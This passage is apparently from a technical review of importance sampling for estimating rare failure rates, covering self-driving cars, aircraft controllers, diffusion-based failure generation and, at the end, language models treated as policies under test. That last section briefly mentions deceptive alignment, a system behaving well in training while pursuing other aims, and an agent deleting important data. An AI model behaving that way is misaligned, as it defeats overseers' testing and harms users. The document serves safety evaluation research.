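Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on a four-kilometre motorway loop and on an urban test track in Michigan, while a simulator surrounded it with virtual traffic. Their method needed 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 on the urban track. The researchers estimated that plain Monte Carlo would need 25 million and 21 million tests to reach the same precision, more than 100,000 times as many.

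That figure is not comparable with the savings in simulation. Testing with the realistic traffic model would still have taken about 10,000 loops, so the researchers replaced it with a simplified one, and the crash rates apply to the simplified traffic. The virtual cars also sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio, so the experiment tested its planning and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles. Driving 25 million loops would mean covering 100 million kilometres, so the saving has to be calculated from the estimated crash rate, and it will be too high if that rate is too low.

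### Dropping weights after the rollouts

A tester sometimes has rollouts from one policy and wants to know how another would perform. The importance weights have a factor for every step, including steps where the choice of action made no difference. Bossens and Thomas (2024), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, leave those factors out.

Write the full weight as A · B, where A is the product of the factors to be dropped and B is the product of the rest, and let G be the total reward. The correct answer is the average of A · B · G. Because A is itself a valid importance weight, its average is 1, and so

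average of A · B · G = average of B · G + covariance of A and B · G.

Leaving out A therefore biases the estimate by exactly the covariance, which is zero if the dropped choices are unrelated to the outcome. But the bound on the variance then grows exponentially with the number of factors kept instead of with the horizon. If each factor can be at most 2, the largest possible weight over 200 steps is about 10⁶⁰. If only ten factors are kept, it is 1,024.

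Bossens and Thomas learn a model of the environment and use it to drop states where all actions have predicted values within a chosen tolerance of one another. In a small test problem where a "lift" carries the agent to the end of a line whatever action it takes, dropping these states reduced the typical error from 0.55 to 0.06 when the true value was 1. The benefit was much smaller in a taxi problem with 2,000 states. The mean squared error of a standard weighted estimator fell by about 3% at a horizon of 1,000 steps and rose by 7% at 250 steps.

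None of these tests involved rare failures, for which the method looks risky. Its bias is at most the number of dropped factors times the sum of the tolerance and the model's error. For the F-16, with 200 steps and a combined error of one in a million per step, the bias could be as large as 2 × 10⁻⁴, about three times the failure probability. A tester who controls the simulator can avoid this bias by leaving the disturbances unaltered in the states where the method drops factors, as Feng and colleagues do, because those factors are then exactly 1.

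### Training on better examples of failure

Feng and colleagues had a formula for recognising danger on the road. Without such a formula, the proposal has to learn from rollouts which disturbances matter. The 2022 policy-gradient method weighted each failing rollout by its full product of factors, so a single rollout could dominate an update. In December 2024, Delecki and colleagues kept that method's objective, the KL divergence from the natural failures to the proposal, but supplied the examples differently.

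Minimising that divergence amounts to making natural failures as probable as possible under the proposal. If the tester had a set of natural failures, training would need no weights at all. The algorithm builds an approximate set while it runs. It begins with the two small networks that generate disturbances, pretrained to imitate the ordinary distribution, and a stored set of N rollouts drawn from them. It then repeats these steps:

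1. Run N new rollouts with the current proposal, and record each one's weight and whether it failed.
2. Compare each new rollout with one in the stored set, and replace the old one with probability w̃(new)/w̃(old), or always if the new weight is larger.
3. Adjust the networks to make the stored disturbances more probable in the states where they occurred, counting all stored rollouts equally.

Step 2 is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It would fill the set with rollouts in their natural proportions if it were repeated for long enough with a fixed proposal. A rollout with a huge weight can still distort training, because it stays in the set for many rounds before another replaces it. But it is only one of N examples in each update, whereas under the 2022 method it could outweigh all the others combined.

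The comparison fails if the weights use a strict yes-or-no definition of failure. Safe rollouts then have a weight of zero, and since nearly all early rollouts are safe, the set would have no way to improve. Delecki and colleagues therefore soften the boundary. If f(τ) is a danger score and γ the failure threshold, the comparison uses

w̃(τ) = [p(τ)/q(τ)] · 1 / (1 + exp[−(f(τ) − γ)/β]),

with β = 0.01. A rollout that falls 0.05 short of the threshold gets almost 150 times the weight of one that falls 0.10 short, other things being equal. The stored set can therefore climb toward failure, as long as the tester has a graded score.

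The softened boundary and the stored set affect only the training. For the final estimate, the algorithm uses every recorded rollout, applies the strict definition of failure, and weights each rollout by the proposal that generated it. Errors in training can therefore make the estimate noisy without biasing it. Some of the noise comes from the early rounds, when the proposal is still close to the ordinary distribution. If the pendulum falls in one of those rounds, that rollout has a weight near 1. In a test of 50,000 rollouts, it would add about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, as much as μ itself.

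### Four systems, 50,000 rollouts each

Delecki and colleagues tested the new method alongside the 2022 one, on the same four systems and with the same ten trials of 50,000 rollouts. They compared the estimates with a reference value from ten million plain rollouts. The last two columns give the average error as a fraction of μ, ignoring sign.

| System | μ | Numbers in the state | Disturbance numbers × steps | Cross-entropy method | New method |
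|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 1 × 20 | 53% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 5 × 100 | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 1 × 40 | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 6 × 200 | 113% | 9% |

The 2022 policy-gradient method underestimated the true failure rate by about 91% on the two aircraft problems. The new method's average signed errors were between −5% and +6% on all four systems, so it shows no clear bias. To match its accuracy, plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 18 times as many rollouts on collision avoidance, 25 times as many on the crosswalk and the F-16, and 180 times as many on the pendulum. These reductions are much smaller than those of Feng and colleagues, but they take training into account, and the failures were hundreds of times more common than crashes on the 400-metre drive.

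For the pendulum, an error of 6% is about as small as this experiment could detect. Ten million plain rollouts contain only about 196 falls, so the reference value has a typical error of 7%.

The learned proposals make physical sense. On the F-16, the proposal increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the safety system pitches the aircraft up, which delays the manoeuvre until it is too late. On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method pushed in only one direction and found one of the two failure types. The new method found both, even though it uses a single bell curve in each state, because the curve changes with the state. Whichever way the first few torques tilt the rod, the proposal pushes it further in that direction.

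The collision-avoidance estimates remain the least reliable. Their signed errors have a standard deviation of 27%, compared with 6% to 13% on the other systems. A likely reason is that the proposal still doesn't control the random encounter that starts each rollout. Delecki and colleagues also tested the softened boundary and the Markov chain together, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

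### Generating whole failures with diffusion models

A bell curve for each step can't represent every pattern of disturbances, so the Delecki group proposed more flexible distributions as the next step. They had already tried one for a different purpose earlier in 2024. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate a rollout's entire sequence of disturbances, which is 1,200 numbers for the F-16.

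To train a diffusion model, a program mixes a little random noise into a known sequence at each of K stages until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse each stage. To generate a new sequence, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network K times. In this method, the network also receives a desired safety margin, such as how far from the landing pad's edge a spacecraft should touch down.

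The training uses a moving threshold, like the cross-entropy method. The program simulates 10,000 sequences from the ordinary distribution and sets the first threshold at the median or the 30th percentile of their safety margins. It trains the model on these sequences, then requests new sequences from it with margins between that threshold and failure. It simulates the new sequences, lowers the threshold, and retrains the model on all sequences so far whose margins fall below it.

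The method is impressive at finding failures. A lunar lander with 400 random inputs missed its pad in 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ of ordinary landings, so 100,000 ordinary simulations would most likely contain no failures. After training with a budget of 100,000 simulations, two thirds of the model's sequences caused a failure. Coverage in the table is the share of 1,000 natural failures that have at least one generated failure close by.

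| | Lander: share failing | Lander: coverage | F-16: share failing | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 | 69% | 0.98 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 | 41% | 0.002 |
| Cross-entropy method, two bell curves | 0% | none | 42% | 0.34 |

The paper's failure probabilities come from plain Monte Carlo, not the diffusion model. For the lander, that took two billion rollouts and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. High coverage doesn't guarantee that the model samples failures in their natural proportions, because one nearby sample counts as much as a hundred. The cross-entropy method weights its training examples by p/q to keep the proportions right. The diffusion algorithm uses the ordinary distribution only to generate its first batch, so if an early model favours one failure type, later rounds don't correct the bias.

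To calculate a failure rate, the tester would need the probability that the model generates each sequence. A simple formula gives this probability for a bell curve. A diffusion model can reach the same sequence by many routes through the noise, so the sequence's probability is the sum over all of them. The tester could weight the complete route instead, but the weight would again be a long product, with one factor per denoising stage.

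*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared generated sensor errors with natural failures at an intersection. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced far too many failures of a rare type and too few of two common ones, while the diffusion model matched the natural pattern better. Up to 21% of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision. This too tests how realistic the failures are, and it gives no weighted estimate of μ.

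*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and Williams, 2026) estimates rare-event probabilities with a diffusion model, though not for testing controllers. The method guides a population of weighted samples toward a rare event and calculates its probability from the weights. On a climate model, it gave accurate probabilities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain Monte Carlo. The diffusion model is the simulator here, so the ordinary distribution is whatever the model generates without guidance.

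A driving version would need a diffusion model of ordinary traffic, and the result would be the failure rate in that model's traffic. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a model in *Evaluation as Evolution*. They steer only a few of its vehicles, chosen by how much collision risk they pose. This found up to 21% more collisions than the best competing method, but the researchers used the collisions to retrain the driving policy and didn't estimate a failure rate. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that guiding a diffusion model can amount to exact importance sampling, but it also applies the method to searching for failures.

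### A commercial truck

The most realistic test of diffusion-based failure sampling is the July 2026 study by Warner and colleagues, who worked with the trucking company Torc Robotics. They found failures but did not measure a failure rate. The commercial planner they tested was much harder to crash than the simple driving rules common in academic work. It had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a standard rule-based driver under the same sensor noise hit the vehicle cutting in front of it in 40% of runs.

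At 50 metres, that noise causes an error with a standard deviation of two metres in the other vehicle's position along the road. The researchers trained the diffusion model on 1,000 runs, half of them with ordinary noise, and then drew 300 sequences from it. Nine caused a collision and ten more a near miss. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle, so the researchers attribute only five to the planner.

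Adaptive stress testing caused far more collisions, and each cost about two cents of computing time, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion model. It still caused collisions when the other vehicle cut in five metres nearer or farther away. Warner and colleagues found three common patterns in 300 of its collisions. When they replayed the average noise for each pattern, the truck crashed again in every scenario they tried. Engineers can therefore work on fixing these specific failures without knowing how often they would happen.

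The diffusion model's 3% collision rate is far below its rates of two thirds or more on the lander and the F-16, probably because it had a hundredth as many training runs here. The simulator took about 47 seconds per ordinary run, and its operators limited the total simulation time. At that speed, the 50,000 rollouts that Delecki and colleagues used to estimate a failure rate would take 27 days on one machine and cost about $790 at the study's price of $1.20 an hour.

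## Estimates that come out too low, and the safeguards against them

Estimating μ directly from a learned predictor turns the predictor's errors into bias. Using the predictor only to shape the proposal, and correcting the count with exact weights, avoids that bias. The estimate can still be too low in nearly every experiment of practical size, because its average includes enormous overestimates that almost never happen.

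### Reading the answer off the predictor

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways in images. Each test has two parameters, the aircraft's approach angle and its distance from the runway. A simulator turns them into an image, and the test counts as a failure if the network misses the runway. A Gaussian process fitted to the results predicts the probability of failure for every other pair of parameters. The program chooses new tests where the prediction is most uncertain, along the predicted boundary between success and failure, and inside the predicted failure region.

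When the simulator runs are used up, the program estimates μ by sampling from the Gaussian process instead. These samples take little compute, so the tester can draw enough of them to make the sampling error negligible, but the fitting error remains. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal quantity exceeds 4.75, but the Gaussian process puts the boundary at 4.85. The estimate will then be 39% too low, and drawing more samples from the Gaussian process will not correct it. More simulator runs near the boundary would help correct the fit.

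Estimates can also come out too high, as they did when the 2006 table of Ahamed and colleagues learned too slowly.

With only two inputs, a Gaussian process can learn the whole failure region from few tests, and Moss and colleagues report better estimates than competing methods with orders of magnitude fewer samples. They also say the method was being used to help with the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The direction of the error matters a great deal in certification, because a failure region that the predictor misses entirely always lowers the estimate.

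### A proposal that covers one side

Exact weights remove this bias, but they don't prevent low estimates. To see why, take the earlier sum of normal disturbances, Z, which follows a standard bell curve, and count a rollout as a failure if Z is above 4.75 or below −4.75. Each side contributes half of μ, which is 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the proposal shifts the mean of Z to 4.75, which worked well when only the right side counted. The weight is again

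w = exp(−4.75 Z + 4.75²/2).

Split the estimate into the part that comes from failures on the right and the part that comes from failures on the left:

estimate = (1/N) Σ w (right) + (1/N) Σ w (left).

Each part has an average of μ/2, so their sum is unbiased. But under the proposal, −4.75 is 9.5 standard deviations below the mean of Z, and Z falls below it with a probability of only 1.05 × 10⁻²¹. In a test of N rollouts, the probability that the left part is anything but zero is therefore about N × 10⁻²¹. A computer running a billion rollouts per second would take about 30,000 years to produce one failure on the left. Until then, the estimate consists of the right part alone and settles at μ/2.

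The average is correct only because it includes what would happen in that one rollout. A failure at Z = −4.75 has a weight of 5 × 10¹⁴, so in a test of 540 rollouts it would give an estimated "probability" of about 900 billion.

The variance splits the same way. In the second moment, p²/q equals e^(4.75²) times a bell curve centred on −4.75. Half of that curve lies to the left of −4.75, so the left side contributes e^(4.75²)/2, or 3.1 × 10⁹. Dividing by μ² gives a relative variance of 7.6 × 10²⁰ per sample. The tester, who sees only failures on the right, calculates 5.4. After 540 rollouts, the tester would report a failure probability of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ with a typical error of 10%. After a million rollouts, the reported error would be 0.2%, but the estimate would still be half the true value.

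*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this, in which failure means landing above γ or below −kγ, for any k between 0 and 3. The proposal again covers only the right side. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially, while the estimate concentrates on the probability of the right side alone. The symmetric example has k = 1, and smaller values of k make the underestimate worse. If k is 0.8, the left boundary is at −3.8, failures on the left are 71 times as common as those on the right, and the tester reports 1.4% of the true rate, still with a reported error of 10%. At k = 2, the left side contributes so little to μ that missing it does no harm, although the true relative variance is still about 6 × 10¹⁵.

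The same thing happened with a learned proposal on the pendulum. When Corso and colleagues trained a single policy-gradient proposal with continuous torques, the estimates missed half the failures. The average signed error was −0.51, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 over ten trials, so a tester who repeated the whole experiment ten times, including training, would have found close agreement on the wrong answer. With two proposals, the average error was −0.04, but the standard deviation was six times as large, at 0.12.

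### What effective sample size measures

The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that the observed weights are worth. Applied to the failures, it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢFᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢFᵢ)².

If all the observed failures have the same weight, this equals the number of failures. If one outweighs the rest, it is close to 1. Dividing N by it gives the average squared weight over the square of the average weight, so

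ESS = N / (1 + observed relative variance).

In the two-sided example, a test of 540 rollouts contains about 270 failures and has an effective sample size of about 85, which looks healthy. The effective sample size computed from the true relative variance would be practically zero. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), a longer version of the paper by Arief, Bai and colleagues, bounds the observed ratio explicitly. With high probability, the ratio is not much above a quantity that grows only in proportion to γ and equals 6.4 in this example. Their theorem therefore implies that the effective sample size will almost always look good.

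A better formula would not correct the estimate. Suppose one tester has the two-sided system and another has a system that fails only on the right. If both use the same proposal and the same random numbers, they get identical rollouts, weights and failures, except with a probability of about N × 10⁻²¹. Their shared estimate is right for the one-sided system but half the true value for the two-sided one, and no calculation on the data can determine which system was tested. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe effective sample size as a diagnostic of the weights a tester has observed.

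Another common check averages the weights of all rollouts, including safe ones. The average should be 1 if the proposal covers everything that can happen under ordinary conditions. In a test of 540 rollouts from the shifted proposal, it would usually be a few hundredths. This low average doesn't show that the failure estimate is wrong, because the one-sided system gives the same figure and its estimate is fine. A good proposal lowers the average because it avoids safe rollouts by design. Under the zero-variance proposal, every weight is μ, so the average is also μ.

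So the tester needs information from outside the sample, or a proposal that covers what this one leaves out. The two-sided example is simple enough to compare some of the options exactly:

| Proposal for Z | Relative variance per sample | Rollouts for a typical error of 10% | Usual result of 50,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distribution (plain Monte Carlo) | 490,000 | 49 million | Zero |
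| Shifted right | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | 7.6 × 10²² | Half of μ |
| 90% shifted right, 10% ordinary | 2.5 million | 250 million | Half of μ |
| Half shifted right, half shifted left | 5.4 | 540 | Close to μ |
| One wide bell curve centred on zero | 24 | 2,400 | Close to μ |

### Several proposals

Splitting the same number of rollouts between a right and a left shift solves the problem completely. But the tester has to know that failures also occur on the left, or the training has to find them.

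On the pendulum with continuous torques, adding a second proposal corrected the policy-gradient method's underestimate but helped the cross-entropy method less reliably. With two proposals, the cross-entropy method's signed error averaged −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.21, roughly what one would expect if half the trials had found both directions and half only one. With five possible torques, adding proposals didn't help the cross-entropy method. The policy-gradient method needed only one proposal there, because a list of five probabilities can make strong pushes common in both directions. Its average error with that one proposal was +0.13.

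Researchers know that the pendulum can fall two ways, but a tester with a new driving policy doesn't know how many types of crash it can cause. If two proposals both find the same type, they give no more protection against missing other types than one would.

### Mixing in ordinary conditions

If defensive sampling draws a share λ of the rollouts from the ordinary distribution p, the proposal's density is at least λp everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, however poor the learned part of the proposal is.

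With a 10% share of ordinary rollouts in the two-sided example, the largest possible weight falls from extremely large values to 10, and the relative variance falls from 7.6 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 million, which is still five times worse than plain Monte Carlo. Only the ordinary rollouts can fail on the left, and they do so about once in a million. A test of 50,000 rollouts therefore has a 0.5% chance of seeing a left failure. The other 99.5% of tests still give an estimate of about half of μ. When a left failure does occur, it adds 10/50,000 to the estimate, which makes it about 100 times too high. These rare overestimates are smaller and more frequent than they were before the weights were bounded.

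Running plain Monte Carlo alongside the weighted estimate, as Uesato and colleagues suggested, has the same limit, but it can catch the largest errors. If the left boundary is at −3.8 and the weighted estimate is 1.4% of the true rate, a tester who trusts the estimate would expect 0.05 failures in 50,000 ordinary rollouts. The true rate gives an expected 3.7 failures and a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Catching an estimate that is half the true rate at μ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ takes far more rollouts. In ten million, the tester should see about 20 failures instead of the 10 implied by the estimate, which is fairly convincing evidence of an error. But that check uses almost 20,000 times as many rollouts as the 540 behind the estimate. In general, N ordinary rollouts can reveal a missed failure type only if its probability is at least about 1/N.

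### Mass-covering training and constrained mixtures

Researchers call the KL divergence from the natural failures to the proposal a mass-covering objective, because minimising it should keep the proposal from missing failure types. If the tester could calculate the divergence exactly, minimising it would work even with a single bell curve as the proposal. The bell curve that best fits the failures on both sides has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 4.9. A third of its rollouts fail, and the tester needs 2,400 rollouts in total for a 10% error.

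In practice the tester has to estimate the divergence from the failures seen so far. For the right-shifted proposal, the true divergence is 24, almost all of it from the left side, but the estimate from the sampled failures is 1.6. Training on those failures would therefore move the proposal even closer to the right-hand boundary. The single pendulum proposal that lost one direction of fall was trained on this same objective.

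Minimising the divergence can also make a proposal too narrow for the failures it does cover. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, address this with a rule about width. For a standard normal input and a proposal with mean m and variance σ², the integrand in the second moment is proportional to

exp[−z² + (z − m)²/(2σ²)].

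For large z, the exponent behaves like −z² · [1 − 1/(2σ²)]. If σ² is below ½, the bracket is negative and the integrand grows without limit as z increases, so the estimate's variance is infinite. When the failure is Z > 4, the bell curve with the smallest KL divergence has a variance of 0.047, far below that threshold. Lorek and colleagues prove that sampling from a mixture of bell curves gives an estimate with finite variance if every component has a variance above ½. With many inputs, the condition is that each component's covariance matrix exceeds half the ordinary one.

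The rule does not protect against a missing failure type. The right-shifted proposal passes because its variance is 1, twice the threshold. Its relative variance is finite, but it is 7.6 × 10²⁰. Lorek and colleagues state that a finite variance need not be small and that their method can miss failure types.

An earlier stage, added to improve coverage, raises a moving threshold and fits the mixture to the most extreme samples without weighting them. The tests covered seven problems with up to 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with 20 runs of each version on each problem. Without the width rule, this first stage gave a zero or infinite estimate in all 20 runs on four of the problems and in 19 runs on a fifth, but it never gave such an estimate with the rule.

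On a problem with two failure types, they compared their method with defensive sampling that ran 10% of rollouts under ordinary conditions. Both methods found both failure types. The estimates varied by 7.5% with defensive sampling, 1.8% with the width rule and 0.7% with the added first stage. Where the learned part already covers the failures, widening its components works better than reserving a tenth of the rollouts for ordinary conditions.

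The result for one problem deserves more suspicion. In that problem, failure meant that random changes to the weights of an image-recognition network pushed its error above a limit. One version's estimates varied by only 0.7%, but they differed from a reference value by an average of 5%. The reference came from 50 million ordinary samples, which would contain about 3,000 failures and so give a typical error of about 2%. That error might account for part of the gap, but the spread of the estimates was again a poor guide to their accuracy.

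### Upper bounds from a limited number of rollouts

For certification, an upper limit on μ that rarely errs may be more useful than a best guess. In April 2026, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, gave one for weighted samples. It requires independent rollouts, known densities and defensive sampling, so that no weight exceeds some W. If m is the weighted estimate and V the observed variance of a single weighted sample, then with probability at least 1 − β,

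μ ≤ m + √[2V · ln(2/β) / N] + 7W · ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)].

The middle term is a margin for sampling error and shrinks as the proposal improves. The last term allows for failures that have not turned up yet. Because it depends on the largest possible weight rather than the largest observed one, the bound holds even when the learned part misses a failure type.

The test case was a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. Twelve numbers describe its starting condition, and a Gaussian process learned which starts lead to failure. The learned region missed some failures, but 85% of the rollouts came from the ordinary distribution, so the bound did not depend on the region being complete. With a million rollouts and β set to one in a million, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the standard bound from plain Monte Carlo. The true failure rate was about 0.0137.

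Failures at that rate are not rare. When they are rare, the last term makes the bound much less useful. At 95% confidence this term is 8.6 W/N. In the two-sided example with a 10% ordinary share, W is 10, so after 50,000 rollouts the last term alone is about 850 times μ. A better proposal can't reduce it. Since W is always more than 1, a tester who wants a bound within a factor of two of μ = 10⁻⁶ needs at least 8.6 million rollouts, even with a perfect learned component. Plain Monte Carlo would typically need about six million. Accounting for what a missed failure type could add therefore removes the whole advantage of importance sampling.

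### Overestimating on purpose

A better guarantee requires an assumption about where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues assume that making a failing rollout more extreme never makes it safe, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. For example, if all inputs are positive and larger values are more dangerous, then when one rollout fails, so does every rollout whose inputs are all at least as large.

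It follows that if a rollout with inputs 2 and 3 is safe, so is every rollout whose first input is between 0 and 2 and whose second is between 0 and 3. Each safe rollout therefore defines a rectangle of safe inputs, and the tester can count everything outside the rectangles as a failure. This region includes every true failure, along with some safe rollouts, so its probability is an upper bound on μ.

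Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, has four steps:

1. Run the simulator on an initial set of inputs, chosen so that many of them fail, and record which do.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe rollouts, then lower its threshold for calling something a failure until everything it still calls safe lies inside the rectangles.
3. Search the network's failure region for its dominating points. These are the most probable failure overall, then the most probable one in the part that the first doesn't account for, and so on until the whole region is covered.
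4. Draw from an equal mixture of bell curves centred on those points, and use weights to estimate the probability of the network's failure region.

The estimate comes from a learned predictor, as in the runway test, but step 2 forces the predictor's errors to one side. The search in step 3 can be exhaustive because the tester has the network's full formula, which is not true of the simulator. Under the monotonicity assumption, with normally distributed inputs, Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate falls below μ by more than a chosen margin only with a chosen small probability. The number of samples required grows with a power of log(1/μ), not with 1/μ. (The 2021 version extends the theory beyond normal inputs to other distributions whose tails are thin enough.)

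A two-dimensional test problem with two dominating points had failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with one bell curve found only one of the points and gave estimates about 50% too low, while its reported error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The new method's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value. Using the rectangles without a network also gave valid bounds, but their jagged edge produced 64 dominating points instead of two, and the upper bound was up to 100 times looser.

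Arief and colleagues also ran a version that used the simulator instead of the network to decide which final samples were failures. In this version the network only guides the sampling, and the guarantee no longer holds. On the two-dimensional problem, its estimates were about as good as those of the cross-entropy method with two bell curves.

In the other experiment, a car followed a human-driven vehicle that changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, 15 times in all. Nobody knew the true crash rate. Arief and colleagues concluded that the estimates from the single bell curve and adaptive splitting were too low, because two other methods that could also underestimate the rate gave higher estimates. This doesn't prove their conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible when the likely error is missing a type of failure.

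It's easy to find systems that break the monotonicity assumption. For example, if strong pushes to the right topple the pendulum despite a few weak pushes to the left, strengthening the leftward pushes might save it. Arief and colleagues give no guarantee for such systems, but suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the systems monotone.

The bound also loosens as inputs are added. The limit on how many safe rollouts the network misclassifies as failures includes a distance that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), for n initial rollouts and d inputs. Halving that distance takes four times as many rollouts with two inputs and about 33,000 times as many with the car's 15. The estimated failure rate still errs on the high side, but it could be so high that a good controller fails the test.

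### Surrogates that share samples with the estimator

When each simulator run is expensive, a tester would like to use the same runs to train a predictor and to correct its errors. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, published such a method in March 2026. A Gaussian process serves as a surrogate, a cheap stand-in for the simulator. After each batch of runs, the program refits the surrogate and draws the next batch mostly from where it predicts failure, plus a slowly shrinking share from ordinary conditions. Let F̂ be 1 where the surrogate predicts failure and 0 elsewhere. The estimate has two parts:

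estimate = average of w · F̂ over a huge surrogate sample + average of w · (F − F̂) over the simulator runs.

The first part is the surrogate's estimate, and the second is a correction computed only from real simulator runs. If the surrogate wrongly classifies a region as safe, F − F̂ is 1 for the runs that fail there, so the correction adds the missed failures back. If the surrogate was fitted to data other than these runs, its errors cancel on average and the sum is unbiased.

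Renganathan and Booth also say that their estimate is unbiased, but their surrogate is fitted to the same runs that are supposed to correct it. The Gaussian process they describe has no noise term, so it passes exactly through its training points. At those points F̂ equals F, and the correction is zero. The result is essentially the surrogate's own estimate, with the same exposure to fitting error as the runway test.

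The learned answer can be very good. On a two-dimensional problem with four separate failure regions, the five initial runs missed three regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. With about 200 runs, it estimated a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. A purely weighted count of the same runs was consistently too low. With so few runs and such a smooth boundary, the learned answer was more accurate than the weighted count, even though the count has the textbook guarantee. For a steel shaft with five random inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, the method needed fewer than 100 runs.

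Renganathan and Booth also prove that the method eventually samples everywhere and conclude that it won't miss a failure region, but the proof applies as the number of runs grows without limit. In the two-dimensional tests, at most 150 of the 500 runs after the first five came from ordinary conditions, too few to find an isolated failure type with a probability of one in a million unless the surrogate happened to steer sampling toward it. Renganathan and Booth warn that both the surrogate and their way of building the proposal scale poorly with the number of inputs.

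A tester could make the correction work by fitting the surrogate to some of the runs and applying the correction to the others. Reaching the same accuracy would then take more simulator runs, which Renganathan and Booth set out to avoid. The problem in the two-sided example would also remain, because the correction can restore a missed failure region only if some held-out runs land in it.

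## Language models as the policy under test

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It can be described as a controller, with the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. One complete response is a rollout, and its length in tokens is the horizon. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of ten tokens.

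Importance sampling carries over directly. If p gives the model's probabilities for the next token and q gives the proposal's, a response y has the weight

w(y) = Π p(yₜ | text before yₜ) / q(yₜ | text before yₜ),

with one factor per token. Persistent errors in q compound over a long response just as they do over a long drive.

Some parts of the problem are easier with a language model than with a car. With a car, the tester has to estimate how likely gusts or sensor errors are. A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so the tester knows p exactly. The token also fully determines the next state, which is the old text with that token added. The single-step rule would therefore remove all the variance if the tester knew v, the failure probability, for every partial response. Yang and colleagues note that calculating v exactly means summing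 over every possible continuation.

Finding failures is often harder, though. Whether an AI agent deleted important data has a clear yes-or-no answer, but there is no obvious numerical measure of how close a harmless run came to doing so. Splitting and the usual form of the cross-entropy method both need such a measure.

Some software always picks the model's most probable token, so a given prompt (the text the model responds to) always gets the same response, and a failure is rare only if the prompts that cause it are rare. Most chatbots instead draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can get a harmless response 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The failure rate in use depends on the randomness in both prompts and responses, but researchers have mostly studied the two separately, because one requires a proposal for prompts and the other a proposal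 for responses.

### Rare inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, studied a small version of the input problem. The input is a string of random tokens, and the rare event is that the model gives a chosen token the highest score as the next one. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the motive is that such estimates might help reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while having other aims.

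The models had one, two or four layers, and the targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo has about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million target even once. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs.

Two of the four estimators are importance samplers that search for inputs leading to the target. One uses gradients to find which tokens would raise the target's score at each position, and makes those tokens more common there. Because it treats the positions as independent, it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the same token appearing twice. The other uses a Markov chain to sample whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score.

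The remaining two methods run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would reach zero. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, uses activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. It splits each final-layer activation into a part that affects the target's score and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

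Wu and Hilton scored an estimate μ̂ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To keep the losses finite, each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. After this adjustment, importance sampling performed best, followed by extrapolation and then plain sampling.

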